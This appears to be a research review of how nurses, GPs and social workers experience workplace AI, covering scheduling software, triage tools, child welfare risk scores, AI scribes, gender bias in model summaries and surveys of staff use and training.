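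The research consisted of eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, followed by a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to the Chinese news service Gelonghui (格隆汇) in *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). All of them belonged to National Nurses United, which has opposed workplace AI more strongly than most American unions have, as Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals* explains. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital. The evidence is also limited to what nurses remembered and chose to tell, whereas the researchers at Urbanside watched events as they happened.

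The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose night shift combines the experiences of real nurses. During the shift she encounters at least eight kinds of AI technology. While she is with one patient, a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts to send her to another who may fall. She also spends time correcting AI-written chart summaries and orders. She had asked not to work that night and spent a week trying to find someone who could override the AI scheduling system, without success.

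Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises *WIRED*'s interviews with nurses at HCA Healthcare, the hospital chain that developed the scheduling tool Timpani with the software company Palantir. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida, requested 50 particular shifts over four months and said the software gave her different ones more than half the time. She and others said that it often scheduled too few nurses, or too few experienced ones. On some recent shifts, all four of Retzloff's colleagues were junior, and she delayed care for the sickest patients to guide them. The article also includes HCA's reply that nursing leaders make the final decisions about schedules.

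HCA and the nurses could both be describing the arrangement accurately. A manager may have the authority to change a schedule, but the nurse still works the shift if she doesn't know whom to ask, or if the manager refuses because nobody else can cover it. Schedules also affect how staff use other AI outputs, since a nurse with too many patients has less time to check an alert or correct a chart summary.

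HCA has a reasonable defence of Timpani. It told Gelonghui's readers, in effect, that the opinions of 16 union members are not enough to judge how well software works in more than 130 hospitals, and that Timpani has saved nursing managers a lot of time. Its leaders said they built the tool to ease staff shortages and keep nurses from leaving, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*. Managers at Cleveland Clinic, which also uses Palantir software for staffing, say the software replaced a slow round of phone calls and gives them more accurate information.

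HCA's nurses told *WIRED* that they now spend longer swapping shifts and appealing against schedules, so the software may have saved managers time partly by moving work to nurses. HCA could test whether Timpani has improved staffing overall by comparing staffing levels, the mix of experience, refused requests and shift swaps before and after each hospital adopted it. The managers' savings and the nurses' complaints cannot establish this on their own. Nurses from HCA hospitals planned a protest in Tampa on 2 December to demand that the company end its contracts with Palantir, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026).

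### Sorting requests in British general practice

An AI tool can also fit poorly when workplaces do the same job in different ways. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a tool that helps UK general practices sort patients' online requests. The patient chooses and fills in one of about 100 questionnaires. The tool then applies a large set of clinical rules to suggest which team should respond, how (for example, by telephone or face to face) and how urgently. A separate program searches the patient's own words for worrying phrases and can raise the urgency. A member of staff accepts all three suggestions with one click or changes any of them.

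The developer had worked mainly with practices that received many online requests and had a team of doctors sorting them. Other practices received few requests, or had them sorted by non-medical clinical staff or by administrators with clinical support. The software suited the first group much better. Some practices used it heavily, but in others the evaluators had trouble finding users to observe. Delays also pushed the launch from spring 2023 to late autumn, so practices were learning the system as their busy winter began.

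To prepare for the AI, practices replaced eight urgency labels based on time, such as "3-day", with three descriptive ones: urgent, soon and routine. Each old label had a matching new one, so the share of patients at each level should have stayed about the same. But the shares changed significantly before the AI had any influence. Anyone who simply compared decisions before and after the launch could therefore have mistaken the effect of the new labels for an effect of the AI.

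Because the tool followed fixed rules, the developer could trace exactly why it had made any suggestion. But that reasoning was available only after staff had made the decision, for example when someone investigated an incident. It would help the practice explain a mistake to a patient, but did not help the person sorting requests catch it.

The evaluators found that some practices might save time, depending on how they had worked before. They found no evidence that decisions became more accurate, but they had no agreed set of right answers to test the decisions against. They also heard that some patients had to make more effort to get an appointment, and that the new labels changed the work of the staff who booked appointments afterwards. A practice that timed only the sorting could miss both effects.

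### Giving staff a say in the choice of tool

The people who will use a tool can often spot such problems before an employer buys it. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, says that a hospital redesigning emergency triage needs a triage nurse as well as a nurse who specialises in computer systems. The triage nurse can tell the specialist, who knows how an alert travels through the record, what she will be doing when it arrives.

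Some hospitals involve staff in choosing and testing AI tools. At Mount Sinai in New York, any staff member can propose one. A wound-care nurse suggested a tool that predicts bedsores, and Scientific American reports that many nurses use it, partly because she trains her colleagues. UCLA Health has asked a small group of nurses to test AI summaries and send comments to Epic before a wider launch. According to *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026), workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic also help shape AI investments and tool design.

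Yet nurses at two of those organisations, Kaiser and HCA, have protested against AI there. Employers may consult some workers about some tools, while other workers first hear of a tool when it arrives on their ward. Nurses can also comment on a design without the power to delay it.

A union agreement can give staff a right to be heard. At UC Davis Health in California, the contract let Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that sends alerts about vital signs. She told Scientific American that nurses asked how quickly they should respond and whether the sensor worked on different body types, and received few clear answers. They also doubted that it would catch strokes early, since it could not detect slurred speech or drowsiness. The hospital tried BioButton for about a year alongside its existing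 monitors, then dropped it, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage.

The nurses had raised a good objection before the pilot, but the hospital said it stopped the pilot because of the comparison with existing monitors. The nurses had a right to a discussion but no right to refuse, and perhaps they should not have had one, because staff can also be wrong about a useful tool. A stronger agreement might require the employer to answer their questions in writing and to agree in advance what results would end the pilot.

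Contracts also depend on enforcement. About a dozen nurses at Montefiore in New York say the hospital replaced them with AI software, breaching a contract they had recently won by going on strike, according to The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help*. In California, the nurses' union began negotiating a new contract with Kaiser for 25,000 nurses in July 2026, and AI is likely to be an issue.

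The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026) reports that, at that time, state lawmakers were also considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override automated recommendations about care. Such a law could help a nurse in Hart's position, who knew what was wrong and had to take a risk to say so. It would do less for the breast radiologists at Urbanside, who were free to disagree with the AI but had under three minutes for each patient.

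## Fieldwork in social work

Logs from Allegheny County's child protection hotline suggest that call screeners were good at going against risk scores that were too low, but the logs don't show how they did it. To find out, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The scoring tool was then about five years old, and the county has changed its practice since, so their account is partly out of date.

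### What the call screeners knew

The county published detailed documents about the tool but told its own staff little, because it feared they would enter information selectively to get the score they wanted. Staff learned how to run the tool, but it showed them a number or a default decision without any reasons, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked.

Screeners therefore experimented with the tool. They made a game of guessing a family's score before it appeared, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected the score. They correctly worked out that repeated reports about a family raised the score, but some also thought that adding people always raised it, when a larger number of children lowered it. One supervisor still attributed high scores partly to welfare benefits, which the county had removed from the model in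 2018. Another saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run, with no apparent change in the information.

Staff had much more information about the families than the tool did. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the record of a child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about this visitor, and staff chose to investigate.

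Screeners also considered why someone was calling. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and each report can raise the score. A screener who has spoken to both parents may recognise this pattern, but she could be wrong, because a parent in a custody dispute may be telling the truth. Kawakami and colleagues did not follow up with the families to check. Still, these examples make it more plausible that staff corrected the faulty scores in the county's logs through knowledge rather than luck. They also suggest that laboratory studies may understate what experienced workers add, because those studies often give the person no more information than the AI.

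Staff also objected to what the score measured. It predicted whether a court would remove the child within two years, while they were deciding whether the child was safe now. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, since nobody else can remove a child. Yet several found the score helpful when they were undecided. One used it to check her prejudices when a caller complained of a dirty house, because she might be morally judging the family.

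### Pressure to agree

Staff knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but some believed they had exceeded it in certain months. A supervisor described helping screeners decide whether they had to send a case for investigation when the allegation was minor but the score was high, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some staff said they had gone along with scores against their own judgement.

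Staff who overrode the default also had to write an explanation. The tool's designers intended this to make staff reflect and to collect feedback on possible errors. Staff said they often got no reply, or a reply explaining why the score had been right. Some stopped giving feedback, and workers thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. They later watched the same screener switch from closing a case to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. The screener said, "I have to recommend it", but the score was below the level that triggered the default. People may not notice how much an AI output influences them, or may not want to admit it, so researchers who only interview staff can underestimate its effect.

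The county's follow rate therefore partly measured how staff responded to being monitored. If agreement rose after one of the monthly meetings, a manager could not tell whether staff found the scores more convincing or were more worried about overriding them. The pressure also affected the investigators who visited families. They complained to supervisors about cases that did not seem to need a visit, and supervisors had trouble explaining those decisions because investigators do not see the score. The study covered only 13 workers at one office, so it cannot show how many decisions this pressure changed.

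### Changing the answers to change the result

Allegheny's tool takes most of its information from county databases, so screeners have little chance to alter it. But caseworkers in Wisconsin supplied the information themselves. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) is a study of a non-profit agency there that works with families after the state has confirmed abuse or neglect. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

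Caseworkers assessed each child with a 104-item questionnaire called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). Its designers meant it to help people discuss what a child needed. The state later used the answers to calculate which mental health services and level of foster care the child should receive, and how much to pay the foster parents. Caseworkers repeated the assessment every six months and had to use the results, although they could change the answers that determined them.

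| How caseworkers changed the answers | Why |
|---|---|
| Made the child's needs look greater | Higher payments could persuade foster parents to keep a child who would otherwise have to move again |
| Made the child's needs look greater before a crisis | One child became severely depressed every holiday season and a foster parent had to stop work, but the questionnaire covered only the previous 30 days |
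| Made the child's needs look smaller | The result called for a residential centre, but the centres had no places |

The payment formula also lowered foster parents' pay when they helped a child settle, because the child's behaviour improved and the next assessment found fewer needs. A supervisor said that some of the most committed foster parents received half as much as others who made no effort. Some foster parents exaggerated a child's behaviour problems and pressed caseworkers for the rate they had received for a previous child.

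Experienced caseworkers taught new ones how to adjust the answers without attracting attention. A program director at the agency denied that this was gaming the algorithm, "because that would mean we are gaming all policy". This argument resembles Lipsky's view that the ways frontline workers cope with unworkable rules effectively become the policy. The defence is convincing for the child whose depression returned every year, but much weaker when a caseworker gives in to a foster parent who wants more money.

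The adjustments caused problems even when caseworkers meant well. Some children went to therapy they did not need, which the agency had to pay for. Others with serious needs went to homes that could not meet them. Lower scores could also hide the shortage of residential places, because officials who relied on the data would see fewer children needing one. A log of overrides would not have shown any of this, because the final decision usually matched the tool's result.

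The same agency developed another tool, 7ei, which its staff liked much better. A team met to discuss and score seven aspects of a child's situation, such as relationships and responses to trauma, and tracked how the scores changed. The tool made no prediction. The agency trained its staff in the ideas behind it, brought in experts, and made time for the meetings. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study in the same child welfare system, had concluded that both practitioners and managers need to trust the outcomes such tools aim for.

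Staff may also have scored 7ei more honestly because foster payments did not depend on the scores. Saxena and Guha report that 7ei led to better outcomes, but they rely on what staff told them and did not compare children helped with and without it. Staff found 7ei little use when a court refused to return a child for reasons the team could not change.

Allegheny did not tell staff how its model worked, to prevent the kind of manipulation that happened in Wisconsin. As a result, staff who had to use the score were left guessing what it meant. An agency could instead remove the main reason for manipulation by setting foster payments separately from the assessment of the child.

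### Choosing which conversations to record

*Discretion in Fidelity Practice* (Maschke, 2026), a more recent study from the University of Chicago, describes staff using their discretion at an even earlier stage, before the AI has anything to analyse. It examines a child welfare non-profit in a small rural US state, drawing on more than 120 hours of observation and interviews with 25 frontline workers and 15 leaders. Its results are preliminary.

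A federal law passed in 2018 pays for certain family services only if the provider uses evidence-based methods and monitors whether staff follow them. This organisation used motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Its AI tool recorded workers' sessions with clients and reported how well the workers had followed the method. Leaders were unsure what data the government would ask for or when, so they saw the tool as a way to collect as much as possible.

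A few workers saw the tool as an opportunity to improve their skills, but most found it psychologically unsafe for themselves and their clients, and saw it as another formality. They could choose which sessions to record. Some picked talkative clients, who would give the AI plenty to assess. Others picked sessions with light content to keep clients' painful experiences off the recording and protect their relationship with the client. Others recorded whoever they were seeing when the deadline approached.

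These choices make the reports a poor guide to ordinary practice. Suppose a worker follows the method well in 90% of her easy sessions and 60% of her difficult ones, and sees equal numbers of each. Her overall rate is 75%, but if she records only easy sessions, her employer will see 90%. If she had to record a random sample, the figure would be more accurate, but the sample would include some conversations she had good reason to keep private. Before requiring this, the organisation would need to decide whether the reports were for training or for satisfying the government. Maschke's interviews suggest it had not clearly done so.

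### What social workers valued in AI scribes

Social workers in Britain have been far more enthusiastic about AI scribes. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, published a study of these tools based on 39 interviews. Most were with social workers who had used scribes, and the rest were with managers and technical experts. The research covered 17 councils in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that advises on care law.

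English and Scottish social workers had good reason to want help with writing, since they spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they support, as the institute's associate director noted in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the study (Parker, 2026). Some interviewees said that a scribe had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved only two or three minutes here and there. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that some people had been able to finish work at five for the first time in years. He said that one social worker used the time to ask children how their day at school had gone, rather than contacting them only when she had to, and that many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

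Everyone the institute interviewed about daily use had experience of the tools, so the study contains little evidence about social workers who had declined them. In Dumfries and Galloway, where the council lets staff choose whether to use the tools, Stephen Morgan, the head of social work, told the webinar that the council had trained 1,100 people to use a scribe called Magic Notes. About 300 used it regularly. Some of the other 800 may rarely have had anything to record, but a tool can be very popular with its users even if most of their colleagues don't use it.

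### Errors, and how hard people looked for them

Even enthusiastic users had found errors. In the most serious example, the AI-drafted record included signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage before it entered the council's system. If she had missed it, the next person to read the file might have treated the client as a suicide risk.

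Other drafts contained wrong names, or gibberish in place of names. One included details about the weather and someone's pets when the important subject was a child's distress at fierce arguments between the parents. Every statement in such a draft could be true, so a reviewer who checked only for false statements would approve it. One social worker called the language her tool used to refer to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

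Some social workers spent two minutes checking a draft for obvious mistakes before pasting it into the record. Others went through it line by line, sometimes for hours, and saved no time. Councils had generally made social workers responsible for corrections without defining what counted as an adequate check. A council that judged the tool by average time saved would therefore rate cursory review above careful review.

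All the interviewees were confident that they caught AI errors in their own records, but some had seen apparent AI errors in colleagues' records. Some interviewees were therefore probably wrong about their own checking, unless all the colleagues who missed errors were outside the study. The interviews do not show how often this happened, because nobody compared the finished records with the recordings.

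Social workers also decided when to leave the scribe off. Some avoided it with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia, and worried about children who had bad memories of recorded police interviews. Others used it only for internal meetings, or to dictate notes between appointments. Some councils banned scribes from statutory work, while others encouraged them wherever possible. Some police forces would not allow them in meetings with social workers and children. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute asked regulators and councils to agree guidance on statutory processes and formal proceedings.

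### How councils tested and bought the tools

Dumfries and Galloway's experience shows why a council might move quickly. A survey found that its children's social workers worked an average of nine hours a week beyond their paid hours. Morgan considered hiring administrators, but he had no budget for them and did not want to cut social workers to pay for them. After seeing a demonstration of Magic Notes, he tested it in an adult protection team with many vacancies. The council reported savings of up to nine hours a week there, and he then extended it to the whole service.

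If a scribe saves a social worker nine hours of unpaid work, she gets her evenings back, but the council's wage bill stays the same and she sees no more families. Her free evenings are a benefit, particularly for a service that struggles to keep staff. But a council that has promised its finance department savings may be disappointed, and could try to recover them by giving her more cases. Morgan said he had ruled this out from the start, though he knew of other areas that had not.

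The institute found that shortages of money and staff encouraged councils elsewhere to run short, light pilots and sometimes to simplify the buying process. Councils had mostly bought AI scribes to relieve those shortages, so they measured whether the tools saved time. Some well-resourced councils examined several kinds of effect and consulted people with experience of care, and others wanted to but lacked the resources.

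Time is also much easier to measure than quality of care. A council can compare how long assessments took before and after it introduced the scribe, and get a figure within weeks. To find out whether people received better care, it would have to follow them for months and separate the scribe's effect from changes in staffing, funding and the families themselves. Accuracy is harder to measure than time but easier than quality of care, since a council could check a sample of records against their recordings if it had kept them.

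Some suppliers offer to design a pilot and evaluation jointly with each council. This helps councils that lack researchers, but it also lets a company help evaluate its own product. When staff use a general AI tool without approval, there may be no evaluation. According to Parker, buyers had no detailed information on how rival AI scribes compared on accuracy or bias.

The checking that councils left undefined matters to unpaid carers. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) asked carers in England to read about a care assessment. Each carer was randomly assigned a version in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI scribe and checked its summary, or used a scribe with no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply on nearly every measure when no check was mentioned. With a check, carers rated the scribe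 above handwritten notes for transparency but below them for privacy and for treating the person as an individual. Many people would probably accept a scribe if they understood that someone would check its summary properly, but for some of the records in the institute's study, the check consisted of two minutes of reading.

### Bias that reviewers cannot see in one summary

A social worker who was in the room can recognise an invented suicide risk in an AI summary. She is much less likely to notice that the tool describes women's needs slightly more mildly than men's, because the emphasis in each summary may be reasonable on its own and she would have to compare hundreds to find a pattern.

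In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested whether language models summarise case notes differently depending on the person's gender. He took real notes about 617 people receiving adult social care from a London council and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. Language models then summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Because the notes were otherwise the same, a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model's treatment of gender.

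Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often about men. In one pair of summaries based on the same notes, Gemma described the man as 84, with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent and able to look after herself despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. These results do not establish how biased current AI scribes are, because both models are now old and Rickman tested summaries of written notes rather than conversations.

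The difference in wording could still affect who gets help. *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, a study by Joung, Nam and colleagues of a scribe for older people's care in South Korea, points out that social work records help determine eligibility and whose needs the welfare system recognises. If a manager decides on a care package from the summary alone, the woman might get less support than a man in the same condition. Rickman did not test whether the wording changed actual decisions.

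Telling social workers to read more carefully would not solve this. If a scribe mentioned mobility problems for 80% of men who have them and 70% of women who have them, an auditor would need about 290 summaries for each sex to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and would first have to establish who had the problem. A council or supplier could find it more easily by repeating Rickman's swap on old case notes before the council bought the tool, and again whenever the supplier changed the model. His results depended heavily on which model was used, and social workers do not choose the model.

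### Scribes that interpret

By August 2026, councils were asking how far an AI scribe should go beyond recording what people said. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports on discussions held by the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), a charity that supports good practice in care. SCIE spoke to four technology suppliers and two other organisations, then held a meeting with 54 people from councils and the wider sector. SCIE describes the report as a briefing rather than formal research, so the report is better evidence of what worried people than of how often problems occurred.

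Participants described practitioners using AI to transcribe and summarise visits and to organise their reflections afterwards. Councils were also using sensors in people's homes to judge whether someone had too much or too little support. Lacey lists ten emerging problems, including unresolved rules on consent, the use of AI in assessing whether someone has the mental capacity to make a decision, and surveillance by home sensors. Participants agreed that a human should oversee AI, but asked what meaningful review would look like in a busy team.

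They were particularly concerned about AI that makes inferences. If a mother says she has slept badly since her partner left, the draft might describe her as struggling to cope after a relationship breakdown. That may be correct, but she did not say it, and the social worker may not have thought it until she read the draft. Once the social worker signs it, later readers will take it as her professional opinion. Morgan calls his council's scribe a Dictaphone and a typist, and says the council does not ask it to analyse anything. Yet the scribe also lists agreed actions, so it has to select what was important.

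New staff may be especially vulnerable because they learn to analyse a family's situation partly by writing about it, and could miss that practice if an AI writes the first draft. Participants also recognised that banning AI might lead people to use it without approval. An employer could instead have new social workers write some assessments unaided before they use an AI scribe, which would also give supervisors a better idea of how well each worker could check the scribe's drafts.

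### Why staff resisted scores and welcomed scribes

A risk score bears directly on the decision social workers regard as their expertise, while a scribe mainly takes over paperwork that many of them dislike. Parker says that earlier data tools in public services conflicted with professional judgement in a way that scribes mostly have not. Staff also had more discretion over scribes. Allegheny's screeners had to run the tool and explain their overrides, whereas most social workers in the Ada Lovelace study could decide when to use a scribe and what to do with the time it saved.

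The Chicago study suggests that these conditions matter more than the technology. Its AI also processed conversations between workers and clients, but it produced a report on the worker instead of a time-saving draft, and most workers disliked it. Staff might react similarly if a council began using scribe recordings to assess them.

Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers chose interviewees. Kawakami and colleagues spoke to people whose job required them to use the score, including one who hated it. The Ada Lovelace researchers mostly spoke to people who had used scribes, often by choice. The studies also took place in different countries and several years apart.

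Popularity does not make scribes safer. Allegheny's staff distrusted the score and compared it with what they knew about the family, whereas a social worker who likes her scribe and has found its last 50 drafts accurate may check the next one less carefully. She is better placed than a call screener to catch an invented statement, but the draft becomes part of the record that colleagues and courts rely on later, when they may have no other account of the conversation.

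Workers bear much of the responsibility in both cases. Allegheny's supervisors feared that managers would blame them for overriding the score too often. Social workers using scribes accepted responsibility for every draft, and Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reported the institute's warning that errors could bring them "professional or legal repercussions". In *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue that organisations tend to underrate the expertise of social workers, teachers and home carers, impose tools on them, and then blame them for the tools' failures. Councils have mostly avoided imposing scribes, but they have left each social worker to decide what counts as an adequate check, which makes it easy to blame the worker when an error gets through.

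She may also lose her discretion over how to use the time saved. One team leader told the institute that councils could later use that time to justify larger caseloads or quicker appointments. Social workers who now spend an hour correcting a draft would then have to choose between checking it properly and seeing the next family on time.

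## Surveys of staff and managers

Surveys of frontline staff give very different figures for how many use AI. In two surveys from 2026, the share was 25% among American nurses and 90% among NHS health professionals.

### How many staff use AI

University researchers surveyed UK family doctors (GPs) about generative AI two years running, as reported in Digital Health's *One in five GPs using AI tools in clinical practice* (2024) and Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports a larger survey, which the health think tank ran with the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). Robinson's *Survey* (2026) describes a survey funded by Heidi, which sells AI scribes to the NHS.

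Two of the American surveys are the *2026 State of Nursing Survey*, from the nursing website Nurse.org, and a survey from Incredible Health, a marketplace through which hospitals hire nurses. HLTH's *Incredible Health Report Highlights AI Adoption Gap Among Nurses and Healthcare Employers* (2026) gives the Incredible Health results.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said they used | Share | Who ran or paid for it |
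|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Health, 2024 | 1,006 UK GPs | Generative AI in clinical practice | 20% | University researchers |
| Uppsala University, 2025 | UK GPs | Generative AI in clinical practice | 25% | University researchers |
| Nuffield Trust, 2025 | 2,108 UK GPs | Any AI tool in clinical practice | 28% | Nuffield Trust and RCGP; the health company Optum part-funded the focus groups and report |
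| Robinson, August 2026 | 1,000 NHS health professionals | AI in clinical work | 90% | Heidi (vendor) |
| *2026 State of Nursing Survey* | US nurses | AI tools at work | 25% | Nurse.org |
| HLTH, July 2026 | 2,240 US nurses | AI, regularly | 44%, up from about 15% a year earlier | Incredible Health (vendor) |

Heidi's figure is more than three times the Nuffield Trust's. Use probably grew between the two surveys, and Heidi's respondents included hospital doctors, pharmacists and other staff. But Heidi also benefits from a high figure. It had agreed in July to supply scribes across the NHS in the Midlands, and its chief medical officer used the results to call for more ways for the NHS to buy such tools. Robinson doesn't give the wording of the question or say how Heidi found its respondents. Heidi also reported that 94% had increased or maintained their use of AI over the past year. Only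 90% used AI, so if everyone answered both questions, the 94% must include some people who didn't use it.

The nurse surveys are also inconsistent with each other. *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32% of nurses use AI daily, which is higher than Nurse.org's figure for nurses who use it at all.

Staff who use AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Suppose 300 of an employer's 1,000 staff use AI, and 60% of them reply, compared with 20% of the other 700. The survey would then have replies from 180 users and 140 non-users, and would estimate use at 56% when the true figure is 30%. The Nuffield Trust's figure is probably less affected by this problem, because its questions were part of the RCGP's annual survey, which GPs had other reasons to answer.

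Most of the GPs who used AI did not use it for clinical decisions. Among the 597 who described their tasks, 57% used it for notes and documentation and 28% used it to support clinical decisions. That 28% is about 8% of all the GPs surveyed.

### How much of this use is unapproved

The Nuffield Trust also found that 13% of all the GPs surveyed used only AI tools that their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. So 15% of respondents, and just over half of those who used AI, used at least one tool they had obtained themselves.

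Some of these tools did not need outside approval, because many GPs are partners who own the practice and can decide what it uses. Other GPs may have had no rules on using AI. In the focus groups, GPs suggested that some integrated care boards, which plan local NHS services in England, forbid all use of AI, while others encourage staff to try it. Whether a tool is approved could therefore depend on the area.

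Heidi reported that 65% of its respondents were largely using AI ahead of formal workplace guidance, and Radio Royal reports that 85% of the GPs who used generative AI in 2025 said their employer had not encouraged it. These larger figures are not rates of unapproved use, because an employer that has not issued guidance or encouraged AI use has not necessarily forbidden it.

### Why staff bring their own tools

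These surveys count staff's own tools better than they explain them, but some of the results point to likely causes.

Some employers provide no suitable AI tools. GPs in deprived areas were less likely to use AI than those in affluent areas (27% against 35%), and RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) says practices in deprived areas are less likely to provide it. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* says many social care providers cannot afford customised AI tools and some IT systems cannot support AI. An approved tool would help staff in these places if their employer could afford one, but it would not necessarily replace what they already use. About a quarter of the GPs with a practice-provided tool also used one of their own, perhaps because a scribe that writes good notes can't answer a clinical question.

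Other staff may have found a suitable tool but have nobody to approve it. The RCGP says GPs face a "wild west" when they choose tools, because national guidance is inconsistent. Faster approval would help these staff more than another product. An employer could name one person to approve or reject tools and promise a decision within two weeks.

A ban addresses a different cause: staff not realising that a tool is risky or that their employer objects to it. This does not seem to apply to most GPs who brought their own tools, since 80% of them were concerned about professional liability and 69% about patient privacy, the same shares as among GPs who used practice-selected tools.

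They also had a good reason to keep using AI. GPs in the focus groups said AI's greatest benefit was saving time, which they mostly used to rest and to cut their overtime. A ban does nothing to reduce that overtime, though it may still be necessary if a tool sends patients' details to a company that has no agreement to protect them. A GP who now gets home an hour earlier is more likely to comply if the practice offers her an alternative.

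### Admitting to forbidden use

A ban also makes later surveys harder to interpret. If the share of staff who report using their own tools falls from 15% to 5%, some may have stopped using them and others may have stopped admitting it. Official investigations occasionally uncover a case, such as that of a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria, but they cannot show how common such use is.

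Employers could get more honest answers about the use of unapproved tools with a method called randomised response. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a "yes" does not incriminate anyone. If 60% of staff answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from those who got heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20% of staff use unapproved tools. This estimate would be less precise than one from a direct question that everyone answered truthfully. With 400 staff, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, compared with four for the direct question.

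Nurses may be especially cautious about what they tell an employer. In a September survey reported in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026), 65% of US hospital nursing professionals said their behaviour was tracked. Their answers may not match what their hospital's software records, but people who believe they are being watched can change their behaviour whether or not they are right. Some of Allegheny's call screeners did so when they went along with scores against their own judgement.

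Who runs a survey can also affect its results. In early 2024, National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 registered nurses and members, and 60% said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union campaigns against much of the AI in hospitals, and nurses who shared its worries were probably more willing to reply. Nurse.org's results suggest that distrust extends beyond union members, though its survey asked about the tools rather than the employer. According to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 22% of respondents trusted AI tools to support safe care and 39% were unsure.

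Doctors may not realise how excluded nurses feel from decisions about AI. The publisher Elsevier, which sells AI tools to clinicians, surveyed 2,575 doctors and nurses in 118 countries. *Nurses feel left out of AI adoption*, published by Becker's ASC, reports that 41% of the nurses said these decisions rarely or never reflected their views, but only 19% of the doctors thought nurses' views were not reflected.

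### Knowledge of policies, and training

Only 8% of the nurses in Incredible Health's survey said their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy. Some of the other 92% still worked under a policy, because some hospitals have rules that their nurses have never seen, or instructions for a particular tool that are too narrow to be called a strategy. But nurses cannot follow rules they have never seen, so the low figure is a problem even for hospitals with good policies.

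In every survey, many staff lacked adequate training in AI. In 2025, 95% of the UK GPs who used generative AI had received no professional training in it. Among the US nurses who told Nurse.org they used AI, 60% said their employer had not trained them adequately. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports that 46% of nurses in another survey had received no training. It also cites a June 2026 survey by Philips, which sells medical equipment and software, in which 77% of health professionals called their organisation's AI training unavailable, limited or inconsistent, so that figure includes staff whose organisations offer some training.

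McKinsey, a consultancy that advises health systems, concluded from its 2026 survey that lack of training is not the main barrier to US nurses using AI. Its report, *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*, puts more weight on data privacy, evidence that the tools work, and clear accountability. This is compatible with the other surveys, since people can start using a chatbot without training. They may not catch its mistakes, though, and even the AI-trained doctors in Lahore often missed them.

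Staff seem to know that AI outputs need checking. EMARKETER reports that 83% of the nurses who used AI said its responses were rarely or only sometimes accurate enough to use without checking. In Philips' survey, 65% of health professionals said they had corrected misinformation from AI, though they could report only the errors they had noticed.

Managers in social care are often unsure of the rules themselves. Lepone describes an October 2026 report for which Care England, a charity that represents care providers, worked with the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and two other organisations to survey 26 care leaders. Most used AI daily and felt fairly confident with it, despite little formal training. They saw the lack of clarity about governance as the greatest obstacle, and many had written their own policies. Checking what the AI produced had also become a new part of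 their job.

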